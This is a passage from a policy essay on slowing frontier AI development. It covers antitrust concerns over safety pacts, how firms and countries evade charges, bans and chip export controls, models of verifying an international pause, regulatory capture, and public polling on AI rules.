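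According to Stan, the complaint treats the discussion of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. If courts accept this argument, it will discourage companies from asking whether a safety agreement is legal. The consumers must still prove there was an agreement, since courts don't infer one merely because competitors behave alike. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work may be better evidence of an agreement than four executives' praise for the same essay.

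### Safety cooperation or a cartel?

The opening table could also describe two firms fixing prices. Both earn 6 if they keep prices high, one earns 8 by undercutting the other, and both earn 3 in a price war. A pact that raises the firms' profits can therefore be good or bad for society, depending on how it affects other people. A price cartel hurts customers, while an agreement on caution may protect customers and everyone else from a catastrophe.

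Defenders of cooperation can point out that competitors in many industries legally set safety standards together. Courts judge most such work under the "rule of reason", which weighs the work's benefits to competition against its harms. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies this test to qualifying joint ventures and standards work. He thinks the law can distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. Slower research frees chips to serve customers, although Gan notes that this alone doesn't prove customers would be better off.

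The case against a pact to delay better models is that AI companies compete largely by improving their models, so the pact looks like an agreement to reduce quality. The companies would also save money on research. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) describes a lawsuit claiming that a slowdown could harm people who pay for subscriptions.

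The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would be making a very similar argument if they defended a joint restraint by claiming that racing makes AI dangerous. A joint standard for testing models is easier to defend, because companies can still compete to meet it first.

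Cooperation can also delay safety improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as joint research on a shared problem, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could similarly agree that none would adopt an expensive safeguard before the others, which would help their profits but leave everyone else worse off.

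A November 2026 survey of antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found little support for a special antitrust exemption. Most of the experts thought existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation, and many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Justice Department can, for example, review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to challenge the plan. One expert warned of industries that had set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that developers had already shown their incentives would not keep AI safe. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

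Legislation would avoid much of the legal problem. If Congress set the limit, companies that obeyed it would not be making a private agreement, and American law generally protects competitors who lobby for a law together. A law would also cover a developer that refused to join a pact and would otherwise get the 8 in the opening table. Most importantly, elected officials would decide how much progress to give up for safety, rather than the firms whose profits depend on that choice.

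### What the companies did next

The companies took some steps after the pledge, but none set a shared limit on the speed of development. OpenAI halted training for 11 days from 20 September in response to a specific fault. The White House accord later that month let each company choose its own pace.

Anthropic went further by delaying its next main training run by six weeks and waiting 14 days before using new models for capability research, but neither step limits the release of models it has already trained. Mowshowitz read the company's share filing to mean that it will not slow down more unless the rest of the industry does. This matches the opening table's prediction for a firm that would prefer mutual caution to a race but can't count on its rivals to be cautious.

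In Gan's model, even a company that almost stops its capability research achieves only about a quarter of what a common limit would. A six-week delay is a much smaller step. It may still be useful if it gives Anthropic time to fix known problems or persuades a rival to wait too, but the pledge does not penalize a rival for carrying on.

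## Relocation, evasion and substitution under each kind of rule

A limit on every American developer could stop those firms from racing one another, but the dangerous work might continue. It could move to firms or countries that the rule does not reach, which economists call leakage. Firms could also hide or relabel the work, or get the same result from something the rule does not cover, such as a better algorithm instead of more chips.

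### Getting around charges and restrictions

In the running example, a charge equal to the expected harm leaves the developer with $7 billion if it does the safety work and launches. If moving to a country without the charge cost $2 billion, the developer would move, skip the safety work and earn $8 billion, and the world would face the full $10 billion of expected harm. The developer stays only if moving costs at least $3 billion. Under a ban it earns nothing at home, so it moves unless moving costs $10 billion or more. A ban therefore gives a firm a stronger reason to leave, unless the charge is so high that no firm would pay it.

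How easily a firm can avoid a rule depends largely on whether the rule applies where the firm works or where it sells. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based. If Europe supplied $4 billion of the $10 billion, a developer that left to avoid a European charge would lose $4 billion to save $3 billion, so it would stay and do the safety work. But a rule that applies to sales has little effect on a model that a firm trains abroad and uses only internally.

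What firms hide also depends on the rule. A tax on compute gives a firm a reason to underreport its chip use at any scale, while a threshold gives it a reason to stay just below the limit, or to appear to, for instance by describing one training run as two.

Better methods can weaken a limit on any input, such as compute, by reducing how much of it developers need. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a cap at a quarter of the compute a model needs would delay it by about 16 months. The delay could be longer if researchers need a lot of compute to find the better methods. A tax on compute also encourages firms to save it, but a firm in a hurry can pay the tax and use as much compute as before.

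### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI, which risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, blocked Italian internet addresses from ChatGPT. It restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training. Few people had expected the ban, so economists could compare Italians with similar people in countries that still had the service.

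Many Italians looked for a way around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google's 100-point index of these searches was 52 points higher in Italy than expected without the ban. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, was about 9 percent higher over the week. Programmers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology but fell outside the ban.

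The effect on programmers' work is less clear. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. They found no significant change in Italians' overall output. Less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them. The paper replaced an earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which reported a much-quoted finding that output fell by about half for two days.

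*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for about four months and found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 percent. Tracking users for longer captures work that takes weeks to finish, but it also allows more time for unrelated events to affect only one of the countries.

Investors reacted more strongly. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 similar firms elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, shares of Italian firms in the industries most exposed to AI did 8.7 percent worse than these comparisons would predict, and small and young firms also did worse than others. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. A 6.4 percent loss of output for one month is about half a percent of a year's output, so the output lost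 during the ban cannot explain the 8.7 percent gap. Investors may have feared further restrictions, since the exposed firms' shares had not recovered two months after ChatGPT returned.

None of this measures the effect of a limit on training, because the order restricted a service in one country and OpenAI could keep building models. A programmer can get around a block with a cheap subscription, but training a leading model requires a large data center. OpenAI's response is more useful evidence, since the company changed its product within four weeks to regain one national market.

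### What data protection law did to European firms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to firms anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. Moving its head office therefore does not exempt a firm, but some firms reduced their exposure in other ways. The *Los Angeles Times* blocked European readers. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American parent, so the GDPR no longer covered them.

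Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps disappeared because of the GDPR, and the number of new ones fell by half. Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), found that the number of venture capital deals in the EU also fell initially, by about a quarter relative to the United States.

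The law also favored large suppliers for a time. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked outside tools, such as those for advertising and analytics, on more than 27,000 websites. One week after the law took effect, sites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, though not among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

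The result closest to AI training comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024), which uses records from a large cloud provider. Under the GDPR, European firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than comparable American firms. Demirer and colleagues calculated that the law had the same effect as a 20 percent rise in the cost of data, so a set of detailed legal duties worked much like a tax on an input. Because the records cover a single provider, they could miss data that firms moved to another one.

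A limit on training advanced models would apply to a few very large developers, so it would not necessarily drive out thousands of small firms as the GDPR did. The GDPR is a better comparison for duties that cover every firm using AI, because paperwork that costs $1 million is trivial for Google but could put a startup out of business.

### Chip controls and Chinese developers

American chip export controls are much closer to a cap on compute. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese firms have found many ways around the restrictions.

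Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, got around the export limits legally by designing a weaker chip, the H20. It earned $12 billion to $15 billion from the H20 in 2024, according to Brookings. The Chinese developer DeepSeek optimized its models for the chip, and in January 2025 they came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The US government began requiring licenses for the H20 that April. But in January 2026 it replaced a presumption against exporting the more powerful H200 with case-by-case review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

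In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had also brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip from 2022, into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the compute in the country. Epoch AI combined evidence on chips missing from legal supply chains with evidence on chips for sale in China. Indictments and press reports pointed to nearly 300,000, but investigators probably miss most smuggling. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

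Smuggled chips could cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. For buyers who could find them, the ban worked like a tax of 50 to 100 percent. A partly enforced restriction can become a charge that buyers pay to smugglers instead of the government.

Chinese developers also rented chips in other countries, which American rules generally allowed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts these rented chips, estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute, most of it from Chinese chips and remote use of foreign data centers. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required a license to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centers.

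Signs that the rule mattered appeared within a week. According to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Its rival Z.AI had already missed a November target for its next flagship model and might have to delay it until 2027.

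The new rule only partly explains Z.AI's delay. American developers had also made it harder to train a model on the answers of a more capable one, a technique called distillation, and one of the newspaper's sources partly blamed these safeguards. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model that it said matched rivals three to four times its size. The company thus responded to a shortage of one input by getting more from the others.

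China is also making more of its own chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips as Nvidia's share of the market fell below 60 percent, though their data center chips remained five to ten years behind. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even if Huawei, a major Chinese maker, increased its AI chip output a hundredfold, it would still produce less than half of Nvidia's output in 2027. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) counters that chip controls alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expected the tighter rules to cause short-term shortages but give China more reason to improve its own chips. These views are compatible if the controls only delay China's progress.

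It is uncertain how much the controls have delayed Chinese developers. In testimony to a congressional committee, the researcher Kyle Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind American ones. After the November rule, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, because Chinese developers were also short of money, as Chan noted, and they learned a great deal from American models.

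Export controls show that scarce chips can slow a developer even when smuggling is widespread. A domestic cap on training would be easier to enforce in some ways, since a government can inspect its own firms' data centers but has to chase smugglers through other countries. However, a cap would require officials to know what developers were doing with chips they legally owned, while export controls only have to keep chips away from a buyer.

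### Research that governments held back

Restrictions on research have a longer history in biology. In 1974 leading scientists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the US government issued safety rules two years later. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes how these rules affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team flew to Porton Down, a British research site, because it needed a high-security laboratory to work with human DNA. Genentech, a new company, instead built the insulin gene from chemicals, which avoided the strictest rules, and it won the race in 1978.

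In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Furman, Murray and Stern found in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) that American publications at first fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected number but began recovering after 2003. The recovery came mainly from scientists at elite universities, which could replace the lost money, and from those with foreign partners. In 2006 a Japanese team announced a method of turning adult mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells. Researchers soon did the same with human cells, which let them do much of the same work without embryos.

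The American pause on gain-of-function research covered a narrower set of experiments. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause, which ended in December 2017, halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted 10 of them, according to the *New York Times*. In 2016 the agency decided that experiments it was funding on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, fell outside the pause. It told the researchers to stop if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Scientists still disagree about whether such work should have counted as gain-of-function research. It is hard to tell whether other work moved abroad, because laboratories seldom report experiments they decided not to do.

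These restrictions slowed some research, usually for a few years, and changed who did the rest. They worked mainly by withholding government money, which the leading AI developers don't need. But AI developers would find it harder to relocate than biologists, who can move to another laboratory with a few samples, because they would have to find another data center with tens of thousands of chips.

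### Slowing down by no more than a lead

The usual objection to slowing AI is that development would shift to a rival country. On this argument, if American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, they can delay by at most six months without falling behind. Amodei accepts part of the argument. He wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, and leaves limits that include authoritarian countries to a later agreement.

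Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows why a leader might have longer than its lead suggests. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer. Let *a* be the follower's own progress per month, *G* the gap between the countries and *δ* the share of that gap that copying closes each month. The time the follower needs to catch a stationary leader is

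ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*.

Suppose a follower six months behind has been keeping pace and gets four fifths of its progress from copying. Then *δG*/*a* is 4 and *δ* is about 0.133, so the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, compared with six if it copied nothing.

The AI Futures Project had already guessed that catching up would take about 12 months. Gan calculated how much copying this would imply, but did not measure how much takes place. Chinese developers had difficulty when American firms restricted distillation, which at least suggests that copying matters.

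The leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's main scenario, it stays ahead if it devotes at least about 0.85 percent of its compute to improving its models, instead of the usual 50 percent. But at that minimum it finishes with almost no lead, and the follower creates most of the danger.

Whether a slowdown by one country makes the world safer depends heavily on what happens when the first country finishes the 18-month period in Gan's scenario. That country might be able to prevent a disaster in the other, perhaps with much stronger defenses. If it can't, the other country remains dangerous until it finishes the period too. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in each case.

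| What the countries do | Winner ends the danger from both | Danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Leader uses 5% of compute for capability and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader follows a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Leader uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause for 24 months and work on safety | 7% | 79% |

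The risk ceiling reduces the danger from the leader's own models, but it raises the total danger from 80 to 97 percent if the winner can end the danger. The ceiling slows the leader late in the process, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous models. A rule that looks good for one country's firms can therefore do harm when a rival doesn't follow it.

One response to the argument is to lengthen the lead. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months to the time the follower needs, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. If the leader used the extra time for a longer pause, the 29 percent risk would fall to 18 percent in the first case and 24 percent in the second. Protecting research secrets and limiting distillation could therefore matter more than slowing the growth of Chinese compute. But the estimates leave out the cost of these measures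 and any boost they give to China's own chip industry.

### Why a pause becomes harder to verify

Another reply is that both countries could agree to stop. Gan models such an agreement with payoffs like those of the two firms in the race table. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and inspectors don't catch it in time, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors do catch it in time, the other country resumes development, and each gets 1.0 because both are racing again.

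A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32 percent. At 32 percent, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is no better than the payoff from complying. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without being nearly certain of catching it, but at that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

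Inspectors have to discover cheating before the follower catches up with the leader's frozen models, and this becomes harder as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started after two years, even though neither country's models had improved in the meantime. If inspectors took ten months to discover a secret project, they would be in time to stop one that began with the pause but too late to stop one that began a year into it.

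If inspectors have *w* months to discover cheating, they must work hard enough to average 0.383/*w* discoveries a month while someone is cheating. Gan assumes that this costs each country 27 times that rate. The cost rises from 0.86 at the start to 1.80 after two years. Each country gains only 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so it would rather race once the cost exceeds 1.5, which happens after 18.9 months in the example.

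| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

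The AI Futures Project describes a possible US-China agreement with a five-year pause, far longer than any period in the table. An agreement that also limited new chips could last longer, because growing compute shortens the time available to respond.

The exact months mean little because Gan made up the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. The result changes considerably when the model uses the scenario's own risks. At first, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than resume development after catching a cheat, so its threat to resume isn't credible. After about six months, safety research has reduced the danger enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement can hold only until month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement fails almost at once.

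A rival's fear of catastrophe could make inspections less important. In Gan's example, a country that breaks the agreement alone faces a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If the country believed this chance was above 34 percent, it would expect less from cheating than the payoff of 2.5 it gets from pausing. It would then keep the agreement without the threat of punishment, provided it trusted the other country to do the same. Evidence of danger could therefore partly replace inspections if both governments believed it, but it would not help if each thought its own developers were unusually careful.

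### What inspectors would need to observe

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the major powers want to cooperate, but points out that this isn't enough if one of them might break its word. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after signing it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether countries' declarations about nuclear material are correct and complete, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on this approach. For AI, checking that a declaration is correct would mean counting the chips in each declared data center and finding out whether they are training new models or serving customers. Checking that it is complete would mean looking for undeclared data centers. Chip sales, construction and electricity use could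 provide evidence of them.

Accounting for every chip is probably the harder test. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest, and its central estimate is equivalent to about as much compute as xAI had at the time. Those chips probably have many owners, but a government could gather some of them for a secret project. Registering every new chip at the factory would help in future, but it wouldn't reveal where the existing ones had gone.

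Inspections can also expose information a country has good reason to hide. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) argues that rivals often fail to agree because the openness needed to prove compliance would also reveal military weaknesses. An inspector who can tell what a data center is training might learn how to build the same model, or where to attack the building. Gan's model includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the risk of exposing secrets, so the agreement could fail sooner than the model predicts.

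## Political support, lobbying and the staying power of each kind of rule

Legislators must pass a rule before it can affect developers, and their successors can weaken or repeal it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that a rule's chances depend on who bears its costs and who benefits. When a few firms pay and millions of people each gain a little, the firms lobby hard and most of the public doesn't notice. In the running example, safety work costs one developer $2 billion and prevents $9 billion in expected harm. Divided among 340 million Americans, that benefit is about $26 each, too little for almost anyone to contact a senator about. Wilson thought such laws usually pass after a scandal or disaster, when a campaigner can get the public's attention.

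| Instrument | Who pays, and how visibly | How opponents weaken it | How it tends to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Firms that lose in court; few people see the cost beforehand | Caps on damages | A law that bars the lawsuits |
| Standards and audits | All developers; the cost is hidden in prices | Vague duties, small fines, few inspectors | Officials stop enforcing it |
| Tax | Developers and their customers, as a visible bill | Exemptions | Repeal |
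| Pause or speed limit | Developers and investors at once; users later | Narrow definitions, exempt projects | An end date or a vote to lift it |
| Ban | Anyone who hoped to build or use the system | A narrow definition | Repeal, or a new method that it doesn't cover |

Visible costs make a rule easier to attack. Australia began charging large polluters for emitting carbon dioxide in 2012. The opposition campaigned against the charge as a tax on household bills, won the next election and repealed it in 2014. American fuel-economy standards, whose cost is hidden in the price of a car, date from 1975. Congress left them in place in 2025 but cut the fine for missing them to zero, so carmakers no longer have a financial reason to comply.

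A legislature can remove liability with a single law. In 2005 Congress barred most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products. A similar law for AI would protect developers when their models help someone commit a crime, which is one of the cases where liability is already weakest.

New York's RAISE Act lost much of its force before it took effect. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that cut the fines by 90 percent. The amendments also removed the act's direct restriction, the ban on unsafe releases, but kept the duties to publish and report.

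### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler, who made the idea famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), pointed out that the federal board in charge of American airlines had not let any new major carrier start since 1938, which benefited the existing airlines. Congress ended the board's control of routes and fares in 1978.

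Detailed safety rules can have the same effect if the leading developers help write them. Karpf argues that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every developer to adopt the tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. In the running example, a law requiring the $2 billion of safety work would add no costs for a developer that already did it, but would cost a careless rival $2 billion. The law would benefit the careful developer, but it would also make the public safer. A company's interest in a rule is therefore a reason to read the details closely, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

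A better test is whether the proposal would make the company do anything it has not already chosen to do. Amodei's proposal for a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days passes, because Anthropic has volunteered to wait only 14. His plan for evaluators inside each company does less well, since Anthropic had already promised to invite them.

Karpf also expects companies to capture the evaluators. He writes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. Matching those salaries would require money from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

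Slowdowns can protect the leaders too, depending on the design. Suppose the leading developer's models score 100 on a capability measure and a smaller rival's score 70. If the law forbids any model above 100, the rival can catch up. If it instead limits every firm to 10 percent growth a year and both grow at that rate, the leader moves to 110 and the rival to 77, and the rival never catches up. A pause on all training would also keep the rival behind, while the leader went on selling its existing models and saved money on research.

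David Sacks had this suspicion about the four chief executives who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. Berkowitz reported that, if they didn't slow down on their own, Sacks's other explanation was that the endorsement was "an election-season psyop".

Companies can also capture a government by persuading it to do nothing. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others announced Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favored strict AI laws. Anthropic, which like those donors had a great deal of money at stake, gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

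Many Americans are suspicious of the rules that AI companies have proposed for themselves. In a June 2026 poll of 1,690 American adults, reported in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43 percent thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies and 9 percent thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. A third said they didn't know enough to judge.

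### Is it easier to stop AI than to regulate it?

Some campaigners for a treaty argue that stopping AI development is easier than regulating it. They say safety tests reduce danger only if a developer that fails them has to stop, so a government that wants useful tests needs the power to stop development anyway.

They add that allowing some AI work makes cheating harder to detect. If countries may use advanced chips for approved purposes, inspectors have to show that nobody is using a significant share of them for anything else. Governments also have to keep agreeing on what to approve as methods change. A country that breaks the agreement already has the chips and models it needs, so it could become dangerous within months, or within days if it only has to retrain an existing model. If the treaty had dismantled the factories that make advanced chips, the country would first have to rebuild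 them, which would probably give everyone else years to respond.

This argument assumes that governments have already adopted a policy, and compares only how hard each policy would then be to evade. Critics reply that someone can accept all of this and still prefer regulation, because it keeps more of AI's benefits and may be easier to pass. They also doubt that the difficulty of getting a policy adopted can be sharply separated from the difficulty of preventing evasion, since a government decides whether to comply with a treaty for much the same reasons that it decides whether to sign one.

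The history of arms control only partly supports the argument that a total ban is easier to enforce. The Soviet Union secretly broke a complete ban on biological weapons, while American and Russian inspectors spent years checking numerical limits on nuclear missiles. Germs are easier to hide than missiles, which inspectors can count. A total ban has the advantage only if inspectors can see what it forbids, which is true of a large chip factory but not of research on better algorithms.

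The policy researcher David Manheim thinks governments need both treaties and regulation. National laws suit problems such as fraud, discrimination and compensation for accidents, where countries gain little by acting together. No single country's laws can end a race between great powers, so that needs a treaty. Research supplies the definitions and measurements that treaties and regulation both depend on, and domestic regulation can force developers to use them. Manheim is right about most of this work, but governments still have to decide where to direct their limited political effort.

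In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano (2023) supported written commitments by AI developers to add protections or pause if their models reached specified dangerous abilities. He did not consider these commitments a substitute for law, because some companies would refuse to adopt them and nobody would properly oversee the rest. But he expected them to make regulation easier by giving officials existing practices to build on.

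Christiano thought very good policies of this kind might cut the risk tenfold. A critic considered that wildly optimistic and guessed that even a strong treaty would lower the chance of catastrophe only from about 60 to 50 percent. Christiano answered that his estimate also assumed international regulation. He wrote that a global, lasting and enforced pause covering chip production would reduce the risk further, but he thought governments were unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure that a pause in Western countries alone would help.

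Events have supported half of Christiano's prediction. California's SB 53 made the companies' safety frameworks a legal duty two years later, much as he expected. But the law lets developers choose their own thresholds, and in February 2026 Anthropic kept its framework but dropped the most burdensome commitment, its promise to stop training models that it could not make safe enough.

No government has tried to halt advanced AI development, so the case for stopping remains untested. The closest evidence comes from export controls on chips, which are only a partial ban.

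### Would a pause ever end?

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, objected to the open letter published a few days earlier that called for a six-month pause. He predicted that even a voluntary pause would draw in Congress and perhaps investigators, and that politicians would then polarize the issue. Nobody had said what proof of safety would allow work to resume, so the delay might continue indefinitely.

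*Pause For Thought*, a blog post on a debate later that year, summarizes similar arguments. Matthew Barnett pointed to temporary bans that became permanent and to regulators so strict that the activity they oversaw almost ceased. Nora Belrose expected a culture war over when to lift the pause, in which the state of safety research would hardly matter. Supporters of a regulatory agency instead argued that if regulators tend to err by preventing too much, that is a serious fault for most products but may be acceptable for one that could destroy the world.

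Nuclear power is the usual example. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although high building costs and slow growth in electricity demand also contributed. *Pause For Thought* overstates the benefit by claiming that the country had no major nuclear accident after the commission began work in 1975, since the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979.

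Past pauses have varied widely in length. In 1992 Congress ordered a nine-month halt to American nuclear tests, which presidents kept extending for decades. An earlier halt by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union lasted less than three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. The American pause on gain-of-function research also lasted about three years, and Italy's block on ChatGPT lasted a month. The ChatGPT block was the shortest partly because OpenAI was losing customers and the regulator had told it what to fix. An AI pause would hurt powerful firms, which would have strong reasons to lobby for its end, so Cowen's fear is less likely to come true for AI than for nuclear tests.

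How long a pause lasts depends largely on what happens if legislators do nothing. Suppose Congress passes a major AI law in only one year out of five. A pause that expires after a year unless Congress renews it then has at most a 20 percent chance of continuing, while one that lasts until Congress lifts it has at least an 80 percent chance. The Sanders-Casar bill would tie the end of its pause to a new department's safety rules, so a slow or hostile department could extend the pause for years.

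Cowen was more accurate about politics. The September 2026 pledge led to an antitrust lawsuit within a week. Asked about the idea the day after the pledge, President Trump said guardrails were possible but complained of "negative forces" raising dangers "that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Yet politicians of both parties had begun to campaign against AI, so opinion did not divide simply along party lines.

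### What people support

Polls often use "regulating AI" to cover policies that would affect developers in very different ways. In late September 2026, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults only about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent chose "too fast", with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans giving that answer. Another 27 percent chose "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The question did not mention any policy, so people who wanted better tests and people who wanted a ban could both have chosen "too fast".

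A June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters is more useful for comparing policies because it made people choose between pairs of them (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). One option was a ban, which would have made it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones until research proved them safe (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026). The "guardrails" option required safety measures and security standards for the most advanced models.

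| Policy | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast |
| Temporary ban | Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
| Temporary ban | Ban or guardrails | 66% to 21% for guardrails |
| Standards | Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% for guardrails |
| Testing | Required or voluntary government review before release | 65% to 22% for required review |
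| Disclosure | Support or oppose making companies publish safety-test results | 89% support |
| Power to block | Support or oppose letting the government block a risky system | 80% support |

The disclosure and blocking figures come from Verasight's poll. Going by these figures, most Americans would accept a ban if the only alternative were no rules, but they would prefer standards to a ban.

However, the survey's wording favored standards. The guardrails it described had to prevent AI from helping to create biological weapons and from "evading human control". No developer yet knows how to guarantee that, so the option offered the safety of a ban without its main drawback. A more realistic option, such as requiring tests that might miss a dangerous model, might have drawn less support. The survey also recruited people from opt-in web panels, which are less dependable than the random sample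 AP-NORC used.

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answers. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they would control it. This is close to a temporary ban, which only 21 percent preferred to guardrails. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when a pollster offers no alternative. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety, but this result doesn't show how many of them would have preferred standards.

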